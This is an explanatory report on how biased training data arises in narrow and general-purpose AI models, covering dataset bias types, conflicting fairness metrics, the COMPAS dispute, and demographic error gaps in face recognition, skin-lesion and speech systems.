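# Biased training data in narrow and general-purpose AI models: how it arises, what harm it does and what disclosure can reveal

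## What makes a training dataset biased, and which kinds of model does it affect?

Training data are the examples from which an AI model learns. A training dataset is biased when it differs systematically from the people or facts it is meant to represent, or when it accurately reflects a world that treated some groups unfairly. This bias matters because institutions use such models' predictions to make decisions. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2018) describes this practice as already common in lending, hiring and online advertising, and spreading to pretrial detention, child protection, public health and welfare.

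Biased data causes some of the unequal results of AI systems, though people often blame it for all of them. Other unequal results come from the threshold a bank sets, a rule an agency writes into its software, or the way a judge interprets a score, and a better dataset would not change those.

### How models learn from examples

Suppose a bank wants to predict which loan applicants will repay, an example that *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (Suresh and Guttag, 2021) works through stage by stage. The bank has records of 1,000 past borrowers. Each record contains features, such as income, occupation and existing debts, and a label, which is the answer the model has to predict (here, whether the person repaid the loan). The developers might train the model on 600 records, use 100 to choose between versions of it, and keep 300 for a final test.

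During training, an algorithm adjusts the numbers inside the model, called parameters or weights, to bring the model's predictions as close as possible to the recorded labels. It looks for a function f that makes the average of J(f(x), y) small across the dataset, where x is a person's features, y is the label and J is the penalty for a wrong prediction. Most problems with biased data arise because the average includes only the people in the dataset, or because the label is the algorithm's only standard of correctness.

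The finished model typically produces a score between 0 and 1. Someone at the bank then picks a threshold, say 0.7, and applicants who score above it get the loan.

Developers build a narrow model like this for one task, on data gathered for that task, and it affects the people who deal with the organisations that use it. A general-purpose model, also called a foundation model, can do many distinct tasks. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) counts even a model confined to biology as general-purpose if it can both solve chemical synthesis problems and draw up treatment plans. The best-known general-purpose models are large language models, the systems behind chatbots.

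Developers make a large language model in stages. In pretraining, they train the model to predict the next word or piece of a word in an enormous body of text, much of it from the open internet. Nobody has to label the text by hand, because the word or piece that comes next serves as the label. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights again by continuing the training on a smaller dataset chosen for a purpose, such as answering medical questions. Prompting steers the model through the instructions and examples in its input, without changing its weights.

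A biased general-purpose model can also affect far more people than a narrow one. A bank's credit model affects only the bank's applicants. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports that ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million monthly users within three months of its release, and other companies can build products for law, medicine or finance on the same pretrained model.

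### Two senses of "bias"

Mitchell and colleagues distinguish two meanings of "biased data", statistical bias and societal bias. Statistical bias is a systematic mismatch between the data and the world as it currently is, because the sample leaves people out or the measurements are wrong. Strictly, statisticians call an estimate biased, not a dataset, but the looser usage is now common. Societal bias is present when the data match the world but the world contains arrangements that a decision-maker would not want to perpetuate.

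Arrest records can combine statistical bias with the effects of law and history. Where police watch one neighbourhood more closely than another, arrests are a statistically biased measure of crime. A perfect measure of crime would remove that bias, but the figures would still depend on what legislators had chosen to define as crime and on the history that left some neighbourhoods poorer than others.

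Better evidence can in principle settle a dispute about statistical bias, but a dispute about societal bias needs a judgement about what the model ought to reproduce. *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) gives the example of an image search for "CEO". In 2018 women ran 5% of Fortune 500 companies, so results with 5% women would have been accurate, but Google changed its results to show a higher proportion of women. Counting chief executives more carefully could not settle whether Google was right to do so.

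### Kinds of dataset bias

Two invented cases from Suresh and Guttag show why it helps to specify how a dataset is biased. A medical researcher trains a model to detect heart attacks and notices that it misses more of them in women, because the dataset has too few women in it. She adds records of women who had heart attacks and retrains the model, and its performance for women improves. A co-worker trains a model on job candidates' CVs and the ratings that people gave them, and it seldom predicts that a woman is suitable. He also collects many more women's records, but the model's behaviour does not change, because the ratings are unfair to women and the new records contain unfair ratings too.

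The first case is *representation bias*, in which some groups are too rare in the data for the model to learn them well. It can arise because developers sampled the wrong population (data from Boston may not suit a model used in Indianapolis) or only part of the right one, as when medical records cover only the patients ill enough for further screening. It can also arise when the sample matches the population. If pregnant people make up 5% of both the adults in a medical dataset and the adults the model will serve, the dataset is representative, but the model still has little data about pregnancy to learn from. ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million labelled pictures, is a well-known example of representation bias. About 45% of its pictures came from the United States, compared with 1% from China and 2.1% from India, and a model trained on it did markedly worse at recognising a "bridegroom"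 in pictures from India or Pakistan.

*Label bias* occurs when the recorded answer is a poor or unequal stand-in for what one wants to predict. Suresh and Guttag class it as a form of measurement bias, which also includes badly measured features. For example, datasets commonly use a diagnosis to label who has a condition, but this is unreliable for any group whose illness doctors tend to overlook. Unequal scrutiny has a similar effect. If a firm inspects one factory more often than the others, it will record more mistakes there, and the record may then seem to justify still more inspections.

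*Historical bias* arises when data accurately record a world that treated groups unequally, so it can occur without any error in sampling or measurement. Word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers learned from large bodies of text, place "nurse" close to words for women and "engineer" close to words for men, and embeddings trained on text from a given decade reflect the prejudices of that decade. Yang and colleagues cite an English–German text collection in which the masculine "der Ingenieur" occurs 75 times as often as the feminine "die Ingenieurin", so a translation system trained on such text may well use the masculine form for any engineer.

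Data can also become skewed after collection, through *selection by filtering*. Developers of language models discard web pages that look like spam, abuse or the wrong language, and the filters make mistakes. Automatic language identification classes African American English as non-English more often than it does standard American English, so a developer who keeps only "English" pages will discard a disproportionate share of that dialect. Past decisions can act as filters too. A lender learns whether people repaid only if it lent to them, so the applicants it refused have no label. Mitchell and colleagues point out that developers then have to guess, either by extending the model to people unlike any in the data or by assuming that the earlier refusals were correct.

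The last kind is *bias from human annotators*, the people who read or view examples and label them. Suresh and Guttag class it under measurement bias, since annotation is a way of measuring, but it has a distinct cause and remedy. Researchers studying the Twitter posts of gang-involved young people in Chicago hired people from the community to interpret the posts. These annotators recognised that some seemingly aggressive phrases, which an outsider could easily have labelled as threats, were lines from a local rapper.

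These kinds of bias overlap, and one dataset can have several, but they need different remedies. Collecting more data can correct representation bias if the labels are sound. It does little for label bias, which requires a better label or a better way of annotating. For historical bias, developers can deliberately over-sample or under-sample, which makes the dataset differ from the world as it was.

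Deleting the column that records race or sex usually does little to reduce bias, because other features can act as proxies for it. For example, a postcode can indicate ethnicity. With enough features, a model can often predict the missing column quite accurately.

Suresh and Guttag list seven sources of harm, four of which lie outside the training data as defined here. Aggregation bias comes from using a single model for groups in which the same feature means different things. Learning bias comes from the training method. For instance, shrinking a model to save computation can reduce its accuracy on rare cases first. Evaluation bias comes from testing on an unrepresentative benchmark, so nobody notices where the model fails. Deployment bias comes from how a model is used, as when a court sets the length of a sentence with help from a tool designed to predict reoffending.

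### Unequal allocation and demeaning portrayal

The harm takes two forms. An allocative harm withholds an opportunity or a resource, such as a loan, a job interview or a course of treatment. A representational harm stigmatises or stereotypes a group, whether or not anyone suffers a measurable loss. One system can do both. Suresh and Guttag (2019) mention a search engine that disproportionately showed advertisements about criminal records when people searched for African American names. Associating those names with crime was a representational harm in itself, and there would also be an allocative harm if a lender saw such an advertisement and refused a loan because of it.

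Allocative harm, such as unfairly denying someone a job or a loan, has had more attention than representational harm, such as stereotyping, partly because it is easier to measure. A narrow scoring model mostly risks causing allocative harm. A language model that writes stories, translates letters and also ranks job applicants can cause either kind.

### Measuring unequal treatment

An overall accuracy figure can hide poor performance on a small group, so auditors calculate the model's results for each group separately, known as subgroup performance. In the invented example below, an employer uses a model to select applicants for interview and is assumed to know which applicants are truly suitable.

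| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Suitable, selected | 40 | 20 |
| Suitable, rejected | 10 | 5 |
| Unsuitable, selected | 10 | 15 |
| Unsuitable, rejected | 40 | 60 |
| False negative rate | 10 of 50 = 20% | 5 of 25 = 20% |
| False positive rate | 10 of 50 = 20% | 15 of 75 = 20% |
| Selection rate | 50 of 100 = 50% | 35 of 100 = 35% |
| Selected applicants who are suitable | 40 of 50 = 80% | 20 of 35 = 57% |

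The false negative rate is the share of true cases the model misses, here the suitable people it rejects. The false positive rate is the share of non-cases it wrongly flags, here the unsuitable people it selects. The selection rate is the share of all people the model selects, whether or not they are suitable. The last row gives the positive predictive value, the share of positive results that are correct. Which error does harm depends on the setting. A false negative harms a suitable applicant, while a false positive harms a defendant whom a court wrongly treats as dangerous.

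The impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group. For group B it is 35% ÷ 50% = 0.70. Under the US Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign (the "four-fifths rule"). Ferrara (2026) argues in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* that fixed cut-offs like this raise false alarms for small groups and miss real disparities in large ones. In a small group, a single decision can move the ratio below the cut-off. If an employer selects five of ten men and four of ten women, the ratio is 0.8, and rejecting one more woman lowers it to 0.6.

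The guidelines' legal standing has weakened. In an opinion of 9 June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that they rest on an unconstitutional reading of employment discrimination law. According to the National Law Review, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces that law, planned to finish rescinding them in November 2026, effective January 2027, but had not yet issued a final rule; other agencies' use of the guidelines would not change. Employment specialists interviewed for *Disparate Impact Shift Puts HR in a Compliance ‘Gray Area’* (Maurer, 2026) advised employers to keep checking for adverse impact anyway. The ratio is still useful to calculate, whether or not the rule remains in place.

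### Why the measures conflict

The model in the table makes errors at the same rate in both groups, so it is fair by that measure. It still selects fewer people from group B, and a selected person from group B is less likely to be suitable. Both gaps come from the base rate, the share of each group that is truly suitable, which is 50% in group A and 25% in group B.

In this example, closing one gap opens another. Suppose the employer makes a positive result equally reliable in both groups by rejecting ten of the unsuitable people it had selected from group B. It now selects 25 people from that group, 20 of them suitable, so reliability is 80% in both groups. But the false positive rate in group B falls to 5 of 75, or about 7%, against 20% in group A, and the impact ratio drops to 0.5. Suppose the employer then equalises selection as well by taking only 25 people from group A, 20 of them suitable.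 Selection and reliability now match, but the model rejects 30 of the 50 suitable people in group A, a false negative rate of 60%, against 20% in group B.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the equation behind these results. Write p for the base rate, PPV for the positive predictive value, and FPR and FNR for the two error rates. Then

FPR = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) ÷ PPV] × (1 − FNR).

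If p is the share of a group who are true cases, true positives make up p × (1 − FNR) of the group. There are (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV false positives for every true positive, so multiplying the two gives false positives as a share of the group. Dividing that by 1 − p, the share who are not true cases, gives the false positive rate. If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different values of p, their false positive rates must differ, unless the model makes no false positives or finds no true cases.

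Equal selection rates conflict with equal error rates for a similar reason. A group's selection rate is p × (1 − FNR) + (1 − p) × FPR, where p is its base rate. If two groups have equal error rates but different base rates, their selection rates are equal only if the model selects suitable and unsuitable people at the same rate, which makes it no better than choosing at random.

*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a related result for scores. The three conditions are that a given score corresponds to the same probability in each group, that true cases have the same average score in each group, and that non-cases do too. All three can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or prediction is perfect, and they can hold approximately only if one of those is approximately true. The proof does not depend on how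 the scores are produced, so it also applies to human decision-makers.

This was the central issue in a public dispute over COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants who were not rearrested, black defendants were about twice as likely as white defendants to have been rated high risk. Northpointe, the developer, answered that a high-risk rating was about equally reliable for both groups. Both sets of figures were correct. In the data Chouldechova analysed, the recorded reoffending rate was 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants, so a tool that was fair in Northpointe's sense could not also be fair in ProPublica's sense.

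All of these calculations assume that the recorded base rates are correct, but a biased dataset may record them wrongly. If prejudiced supervisors judged who was suitable in group B, the true number might be 40 rather than 25, and at least one of the table's two error rates for group B would be wrong. A test set with the same faulty labels would not reveal the problem. Mitchell and colleagues note that one reason people may ask for equal selection is that they believe the recorded difference between groups is mostly an artefact of measurement. Someone who trusts the labels has more reason to compare error rates. Calculation cannot settle this disagreement, because it is about how the data were produced.

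### What narrow and general-purpose models share

All five kinds of dataset bias can occur in both a credit model and a language model. The two differ enormously in size, but both fit patterns in records of human life, such as loan files or web pages. People with particular habits and powers produced those records, and the basic training procedure does not identify unjust patterns unless somebody designs it to.

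Bias is easier to find in a narrow dataset than in a web-scale one. Outsiders often lack access to narrow datasets, but someone who has access can usually inspect the data. A hospital can compare the proportion of women in a set of chest X-rays with the proportion among its own patients, and ask a second doctor to relabel a sample. A web-scale dataset is too large for anyone to read in full, and Gipiškis and colleagues warn that filtering out its faults is either very difficult or discards a good deal of usable data.

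Representation bias is a shortfall measured against some population. For a model trained on X-rays, that population is the patients whom the model will serve. A web crawl has no such reference group. Developers might try to match everyone alive, everyone who writes online, or the eventual users of products that do not yet exist, and each choice would make different groups under-represented. They can establish that African American English is rare in the crawl, but they have to decide whom the model should serve before they can say that the dialect is under-represented.

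## How does skewed data make a narrow model fail some people more than others?

A narrow model has a known reference group, the people it will serve, so it is possible to follow how a shortage of data about some of them turns into errors. The process begins with the average that training minimises. That average is the sum of the errors in each group, weighted by the group's share of the data:

overall error = (share of A × error in A) + (share of B × error in B).

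Suppose 90% of the records come from group A and 10% from group B, and the algorithm can learn either of two rules.

| | Error in A | Error in B | Average by group size | Average with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 1 | 5% | 30% | 7.5% | 17.5% |
| Rule 2 | 8% | 8% | 8% | 8% |

Training picks rule 1 because its overall error rate is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 30% = 7.5%, which is lower than rule 2's 8%. Compared with rule 2, rule 1 makes 22 more errors per hundred people in group B and three fewer per hundred in group A. If the groups were weighted equally, rule 1's error rate would be 17.5% and training would pick rule 2. The rules tie when group B makes up 12% of the data, and above that share training picks rule 2. Nothing in the training procedure refers to the groups, and rule 1 also has the higher overall accuracy.

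The example assumes that the model must apply one rule to everyone. If the features show which pattern applies to each person, and the model is flexible enough to learn both patterns, it can keep the 5% error in group A and also do well in group B. Any remaining errors in group B then have another cause, such as too few records to learn from. Separating the causes helps because their remedies differ.

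### Bias, variance and noise

Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, do this with a standard tool from statistics. Imagine training the same kind of model many times, each time on a fresh sample of the same size. For any person there is then a best possible prediction given the recorded features, a usual prediction (the majority vote of all the models), and the true outcome. Three quantities follow:

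- *Noise* is how often the outcome differs from the best possible prediction. Two applicants with identical files may behave differently, and no model can tell them apart.
- *Bias* is the error from a usual prediction that differs from the best possible one. The word has a narrower meaning here than in "dataset bias": it refers to a systematic misfit of the model.
- *Variance* is how often a single model departs from the usual prediction because of the particular sample it learned from.

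A group's expected error is the sum of its noise, bias and variance, so the gap between two groups is

gap = |(difference in noise) + (difference in bias) + (difference in variance)|.

For yes-or-no predictions, some of the terms are subtracted rather than added. For instance, where the usual prediction is wrong, a model that departs from it is right, so variance there reduces the error.

Suppose group B's error is 12 points higher than group A's, with seven points from variance, three from bias and two from noise. More records from group B could remove up to seven points. A more flexible model could remove the three points of bias, although flexible models usually have more variance and so need more data. The two points of noise would remain until somebody measured a new feature that distinguished the hard cases. Chen and colleagues prove that if noise differs between groups, a model without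 new information can close the gap only by predicting less accurately than it could for at least one group.

They use this result to argue against the common practice of constraining a model until its error rates match. In intensive care, a hospital could hardly justify deliberately worsening its predictions for some patients to equalise errors when it might have collected better data. The argument is weaker where better data are unavailable, because the gap remains and someone has to decide whether to use the model at all. It can also be hard to tell which case applies. Developers can estimate variance by retraining on resampled data, but noise and bias are difficult to estimate when there are many features.

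A developer can estimate how much of the gap in error between groups more records would remove by fitting a learning curve for each group. As the number of records n grows, a model's error tends to follow the curve α × n^(−β) + δ, where α and β describe how fast the error falls and δ is the error that would remain however much data of the same kind was added. If β is 0.5, four times as much data halves the part of the error above δ.

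Chen and colleagues found that more training data helped to different degrees across three tasks. One task was to predict from 32,561 US census records whether a person earned more than $50,000. The model did not receive the person's gender, yet it missed 44.8% of the high-earning women and 38.8% of the high-earning men. The gap in missed cases shrank by 40% when the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 records. According to the fitted curves, a gap of about four percentage points would remain even with unlimited data. Much of the problem was among managers and executives, where the model missed 41.2% of high-earning women and 15.7% of high-earning men. This may be because the recorded features explain managers' pay better for men, in which case a finer breakdown of managerial jobs would help more than extra records.

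The second task was to predict the ratings in book reviews. The mean squared error was larger for books by women (0.358) than for books by men (0.224). Here the curves suggested that collecting more reviews for the less represented gender might eliminate the gap.

The third task was to predict deaths in intensive care from the clinical notes of 25,879 patients at one hospital. Hispanic patients got the most accurate predictions, although they made up only 3.4% of the sample and white patients made up 70.8%, so being a small group in the data does not always mean getting the worst predictions. Error estimates for small groups vary more by chance, which may explain part of this result, but the differences between groups were statistically significant. They were also larger for some illnesses than for others. Among cancer patients, error rates ranged from 12% to 30% depending on ethnic group.

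### Why more data cannot correct a wrong label

Chen and colleagues leave biased labels out of their analysis and assume the recorded outcome is correct. An invented example shows, with numbers, what happens when it is wrong.

A clinic wants to predict who has a certain disease. In both group A and group B, 60% of patients with a particular set of symptoms have it. The clinic's doctors recognise every case in group A but only two-thirds of the cases in group B. The records therefore show the disease in 60% of these patients from group A and 40% of those from group B. If the features reveal the patient's group, a model that flags anyone with a recorded risk above 50% will flag all of these patients in group A and none in group B.

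With 100 such records from group B, the model's estimate will usually fall within ten percentage points of 40%, and with 10,000 records, within one point. The extra data brings the estimate closer to the wrong figure. With the small dataset, there was about a 2% chance that random variation would push the estimate over 50% and get group B's patients flagged. With the large one, there is almost no chance of this.

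Testing the model on the same records would understate the problem. The model classifies every group B patient with these symptoms as healthy. Measured against the records, it is wrong for 40% of them, but the true figure is 60%. Giving everyone a laboratory test would provide better labels.

Adding features can make a model with a poor label worse. Models that choose patients for extra care commonly use future medical costs as a stand-in for medical need. Stanford HAI's *How Bias Hides in ‘Kitchen Sink’ Approaches to Data* (2024) describes an experiment in which the law professor Julian Nyarko and two colleagues at Harvard built two such models, one with 150 features and the other with 128. The smaller model identified more patients with high needs and enrolled more Black patients. The researchers attribute both results to the smaller model giving more weight to immediate need than to future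 cost.

This finding means that measuring more variables does not always help. A new feature can reduce noise when the label is accurate, but if the label is a proxy, the feature may mainly help the model predict the proxy's errors. For example, adding a person's address may make a model better at predicting arrests without making it better at predicting crime.

### Why deleting the sensitive attribute fails

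The census model missed more women even though sex was not one of its inputs. This can happen when other inputs act as proxies for sex, even if each is only a weak proxy. Suppose two groups are equally large, and each of five unrelated habits is twice as common in group B as in group A. If all we know about a person is that they have one of these habits, the probability that they belong to group B is two in three. If they have all five, the odds are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32 to 1, or a probability of about 97%.

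A model gives weight to any feature that helps predict the label. If the labels for group B are lower, whether for a good reason or a bad one, features common in group B will tend to lower the score, even if the model never works out anyone's group as a separate step.

Deleting the proxies as well seldom solves the problem, because many of them also carry relevant information. Education, for example, may be correlated with gender and still matter for a job. Ferrara therefore proposes testing whether a ranking still depends on group membership among people who are alike in the relevant features. Another of Ferrara's tests calculates how much each feature contributed to each person's score, then trains a second model to guess the person's group from those contributions alone. If the guesses are better than chance, the first model treats the groups differently. This can happen even when both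 groups have the same selection rate, because an advantage on one feature may cancel a disadvantage on another. People still have to judge which features are relevant to the job, because neither test can determine that.

Deleting group membership from the data also creates problems. An auditor cannot calculate subgroup performance without it, and a model may need it if the same feature means different things in different groups. When Chen and colleagues trained a separate model for each group instead, errors rose in both groups because each model had fewer records to learn from.

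### Shortcut learning

A model can also learn a shortcut, a feature that correlates with the label in the training data for an incidental reason. For example, nurses at one clinic might place a ruler beside any mole they find suspicious before photographing it. A model trained on these photographs may learn to detect rulers, and it will score well on a test set from the same clinic. If a second clinic with mostly group B patients does not use rulers, the model will miss their cancers. This can happen even when the labels are correct and the dataset contains plenty of patients from both groups.

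Training favours a shortcut for the same reason that it favoured rule 1. The shortcut works for most of the records, so it lowers the average error, and the exceptions are too few to raise it much.

Face recognition can fail in a similar way. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* describes an extreme case in which a system is trained with pictures of only one Black person. The system would probably learn to associate dark skin with that individual, and nothing in its training would push it to learn the features that distinguish one Black person from another.

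Researchers often study shortcuts with Waterbirds, a set of about 11,000 pictures in which the kind of bird tends to match the background. A model can do well on the training pictures by relying on the water rather than the bird. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (Tan, Hu and Zhang, 2026) tested corrective methods on Waterbirds and on six datasets with human groups. On Waterbirds, several methods made the model more accurate and its error rates more equal across backgrounds. On a scale where 100 means equal error rates, ordinary training scored 66.5 and the best method 97.8. The same methods did much less to narrow gaps between groups of people, so success on Waterbirds may make gaps by race or age seem easier to fix than they are.

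### Reweighting and worst-group training

When group B counts for too little in the average, developers can give it more weight. In *reweighting*, they multiply each group B record's contribution to the average so that both groups count equally. In the example with the two rules, they would multiply it by nine. *Resampling* has a similar effect by showing the algorithm the rarer records more often. *Worst-group training* minimises the largest group error instead of the average. It would choose rule 2, because the largest group error is 8% under that rule and 30% under rule 1.

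These methods work when the model has to compromise between groups, but they add no information. If there are 50 records from group B, weighting them ninefold makes the model treat the quirks of 50 people as if 450 people shared them, which may raise variance. Any wrong labels in those records also gain weight. The methods also require each person's group, which many datasets do not record.

Weighting groups differently is also less effective for large neural networks, because they can often reduce their error on the training records to almost zero in every group, leaving little for the weights to change. The gap between groups then appears only on new people, where the weights have little influence on it.

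Tan and colleagues compared about a dozen corrective methods with ordinary training, carefully tuning both and using more than 10,000 hours of computing on specialised chips. Most of the methods did not reliably beat ordinary training. Worst-group training improved results for the worse-off group on only two of the seven datasets, and resampling on three. Most of these differences were smaller than one percentage point.

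A general-purpose technique that randomly distorts the training pictures, so that the model sees more variety, did better. It raised the worse-off group's score on six datasets and left it unchanged on the seventh. Tan and colleagues recommend it for making models fairer without loss of accuracy. Their figures support only part of that claim, because the accuracy gap between groups narrowed on just two datasets. On the other five, the better-off group gained more. The technique therefore looks more useful for improving the worse-off group's predictions than for making the groups equal.

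Methods that penalise the gap directly can instead narrow it by lowering both groups' scores. On HAM10000, a set of about 10,000 skin images with patients grouped by age, one such method did this, narrowing the gap from 4.1 points to 3.1 while the worse-off group's score fell from 84.7 to 82.6. *Leveling Down in Computer Vision* (2022) analyses this effect, called levelling down, using the same division of error into bias, variance and noise.

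The benchmark also shows that unequal error has sources other than the data. The choice of optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the model's weights) and the choice between training from scratch and starting from a pretrained model both affected accuracy and the gap between groups. The depth of the network mattered less.

### Face analysis

The best-known evidence of unequal error in narrow models is *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), which tested three commercial systems that classify a face as male or female. Lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of one existing test set and 86.2% of another, so the researchers built a new one balanced by gender and skin type. The systems misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women and at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men.

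Those figures are now out of date. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Microsoft soon greatly improved its system's performance on Black women by balancing its training data. This is better evidence about the cause than most audits can offer, because the errors fell after the company changed the data, although it may have changed other things at the same time.

*Gender Shades* tested gender classifiers, though people often cite it as evidence about face recognition, which is a different task. A gender classifier sorts one picture into a category. A recognition system turns each picture into a list of numbers, calculates how similar two lists are, and declares a match if the similarity exceeds a threshold. A false positive is a match between two different people, and a false negative is a failure to match two pictures of the same person. Operators almost always use one threshold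 for everybody. If the system gives pairs of strangers from group B higher similarity scores than pairs of strangers from group A, that threshold will produce more false positives in group B.

In *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) tested 189 face recognition algorithms from 99 developers for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They used 18.27 million pictures of 8.49 million people, taken from US police, visa, immigration and border records. False positive rates often differed between demographic groups by factors of 10 to more than 100, while false negative rates usually differed by a factor of less than three. With good-quality application photographs, false positives were most common among people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia and least common among Eastern Europeans. They were also more common among women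 than men, and among children and the elderly than the middle-aged.

The two kinds of error had different causes. False negatives depended heavily on picture quality. Black people had among the lowest false negative rates in police mugshots, which were taken with equipment standardised for all skin tones. People born in Africa and the Caribbean had higher rates in lower-quality border photographs. False positives varied between groups even in good pictures. Several algorithms developed in China had low false positive rates for East Asian faces, which reversed the general pattern. This suggests training data is part of the cause, since developers in China probably had more East Asian faces to train on.

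Accuracy has improved much since then. On one of NIST's tests, the error rate of the best systems fell by two thirds between 2020 and 2025. The Federation of American Scientists reports that by 30 March 2026 the best system missed one true match in 500 when comparing two mugshots, at a threshold that allowed one false match in a million.

False positive rates still differ widely between groups. In NIST's figures of March 2025, the most accurate system produced false positives 358 times as often for West African women over 65 as for Eastern European men aged 35 to 50, roughly one comparison in 50 against one in 15,000. Among the ten best systems, the average false positive rate was about 23 times as high for West Africans as for Eastern Europeans, 4.6 times as high for women as for men, and 2.9 times as high for people over 65 as for those aged 20 to 35. Each comparison paired two people of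 the same sex, age group and region of birth, who are harder to tell apart than two people chosen at random.

The largest of these ratios may be unreliable. Dividing one small, uncertain rate by another magnifies the uncertainty, and pictures from different countries may differ in camera, lighting and the accuracy of the names attached to them. The chief scientist of a leading face recognition company told the federation's researchers that the racial gap in practice is a factor of about 1.5, though he has a commercial interest in the answer. How much a ratio matters also depends on the error rates themselves. Doubling an error rate of one in a billion would hardly affect anyone, but error rates are much higher with surveillance pictures, which police searches often use and for which gaps are hardest to measure.

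When a system searches a whole database, its error rates also depend on who is in the database. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) gives an example in which the false alarm rate for East Asian women was about 200 times the rate for Eastern European women. The test database held 94,115 East Asian women and 27,994 Eastern European women, so an East Asian woman had more chances of a false match. If false alarms mostly involve people of the same sex and region, this difference in group size explains a factor of only about 3.4. In another example, the rate was about 19 times as high for West African women. Group size cannot explain that gap, because the database held only 10,675 West African women. NIST warns that none of these figures applies to other databases.

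Some companies have narrowed the gaps. The Federation of American Scientists examined eight companies that had each submitted at least four versions of their software to NIST. Three of them (Toshiba, Idemia and Rank One Computing) had reduced all three ratios it examined, by region, sex and age. SenseTime's ratios had grown, and the other companies' results were mixed.

It is less clear how much of the present gap comes from training data. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* names under-representation in the training set as one possible cause of unequal false positives. But some experiments with balanced training sets have produced unequal results, and in some a less balanced set gave more equal results. Balance is also hard to define. One dataset had equal numbers of pictures of African, Asian, Caucasian and Indian faces, but the Asian and Indian faces consistently appeared larger in the frame. Hairstyles,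 beards and lighting also affect how easily a system can recognise someone. The companies keep their training data private, so outsiders cannot test these explanations on the systems people actually use.

### Skin lesions

A skin lesion can look different on dark skin, so a classifier that judges from photographs whether lesions are cancerous may do worse on dark skin if few of its training images show it. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (Raman, Shen and colleagues, 2025) cites Daneshjou and colleagues (2022) and later work for the finding that models detect melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, more accurately on lighter skin. It attributes the difference to training data in which lighter-skinned patients are over-represented.

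In a newer benchmark, Tan and colleagues trained classifiers on Fitz17k, a set of about 17,000 skin images split almost evenly between lighter and darker skin types. They measured AUC, the percentage chance that a model scores a randomly chosen malignant image higher than a randomly chosen benign one. Guessing would give an AUC of 50, and a perfect model would reach 100. Models trained the ordinary way reached 89.7 overall, with a gap of 2.9 points between the two groups, though the published table does not show which group did worse. Randomly distorting the training images raised the worse-off group's AUC from 88.4 to 90.2 and narrowed the gap to 2.5 points.

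This gap is modest, but the model was trained and tested on images from one collection in which both skin types were common. A hospital that buys a classifier trained mostly on light skin has no reason to expect the same result. AUC also measures only how well a model ranks images. Two groups can have the same AUC but very different rates of missed cancers if the model gives lower scores to both malignant and benign lesions on dark skin and the hospital uses one threshold for everybody.

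### Speech recognition

Representation bias can affect both the sounds and the sentences that a speech recognition system learns from. When a recording is unclear, the system tends to choose the words that most often occur together in its training data. In African American English, "she been told him" can mean that she told him long ago. A system trained mostly on standard American English might write "she's been told", which means that someone told her.

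The usual measure is the word error rate, which is the number of words the system replaced, left out or wrongly inserted, divided by the number of words spoken. Three mistakes in a 20-word sentence give a rate of 15%. Every word counts equally, so the mistake about who told whom raises the rate no more than a mistake in a filler word.

Koenecke and colleagues (2020) are the standard source for the finding that automatic speech recognition systems make more mistakes with Black American speakers. Raman and colleagues cite them for the claim that these systems consistently perform worse for speakers of African American Vernacular English. The 2020 study predates the systems now on sale, so its figures cannot show how large the gap is today.

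Even a moderate difference can matter when a transcript becomes the official record. Raman and colleagues give the example of a courtroom, where systematic errors in transcribing one group's speech could influence a judgment, and later readers may have only the transcript.

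## How does bias get into a general-purpose model?

A narrow model usually learns from one dataset with one kind of label. A large language model learns from several datasets in turn, and people make choices about each of them. Bias can enter when people write web pages, when a crawler collects some of those pages, when filters discard much of what it collected, and when annotators judge the model's answers after pretraining.

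### Who writes the web

Much of the text in pretraining comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that records almost nothing about their authors. In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) therefore collected the "about" pages on which site owners describe themselves, for 10.3 million websites in English. Roughly three quarters of the sites belonged to organisations. Among individual owners, the most common occupations were in the arts, design and media. Software linked 63% of the sites to a country, mostly the United States or the United Kingdom.

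An older audit, *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021), examined where the pages in C4 were hosted. C4 was made from the April 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl and used to train the T5 model. Servers in the United States hosted 51.3% of the sampled pages. For every 1,000 pages hosted there, India hosted 34, the Philippines one, and Pakistan and Nigeria less than one each, though all four countries have tens of millions of English speakers. These figures probably exaggerate the imbalance, because a Nigerian writer's blog may well be hosted on an American server.

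*Position* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) notes that the training data developers have released or described is often at least 90% English, though some recent models also learn from a lot of Chinese.

Varieties of English are unevenly represented in training data. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) searched 12 open pretraining collections for African American English. In most of them, between about one in 14,000 and one in 550 documents contained it. In FineWeb-Edu, which its makers filtered strictly for educational value, the figure was about one in 110,000.

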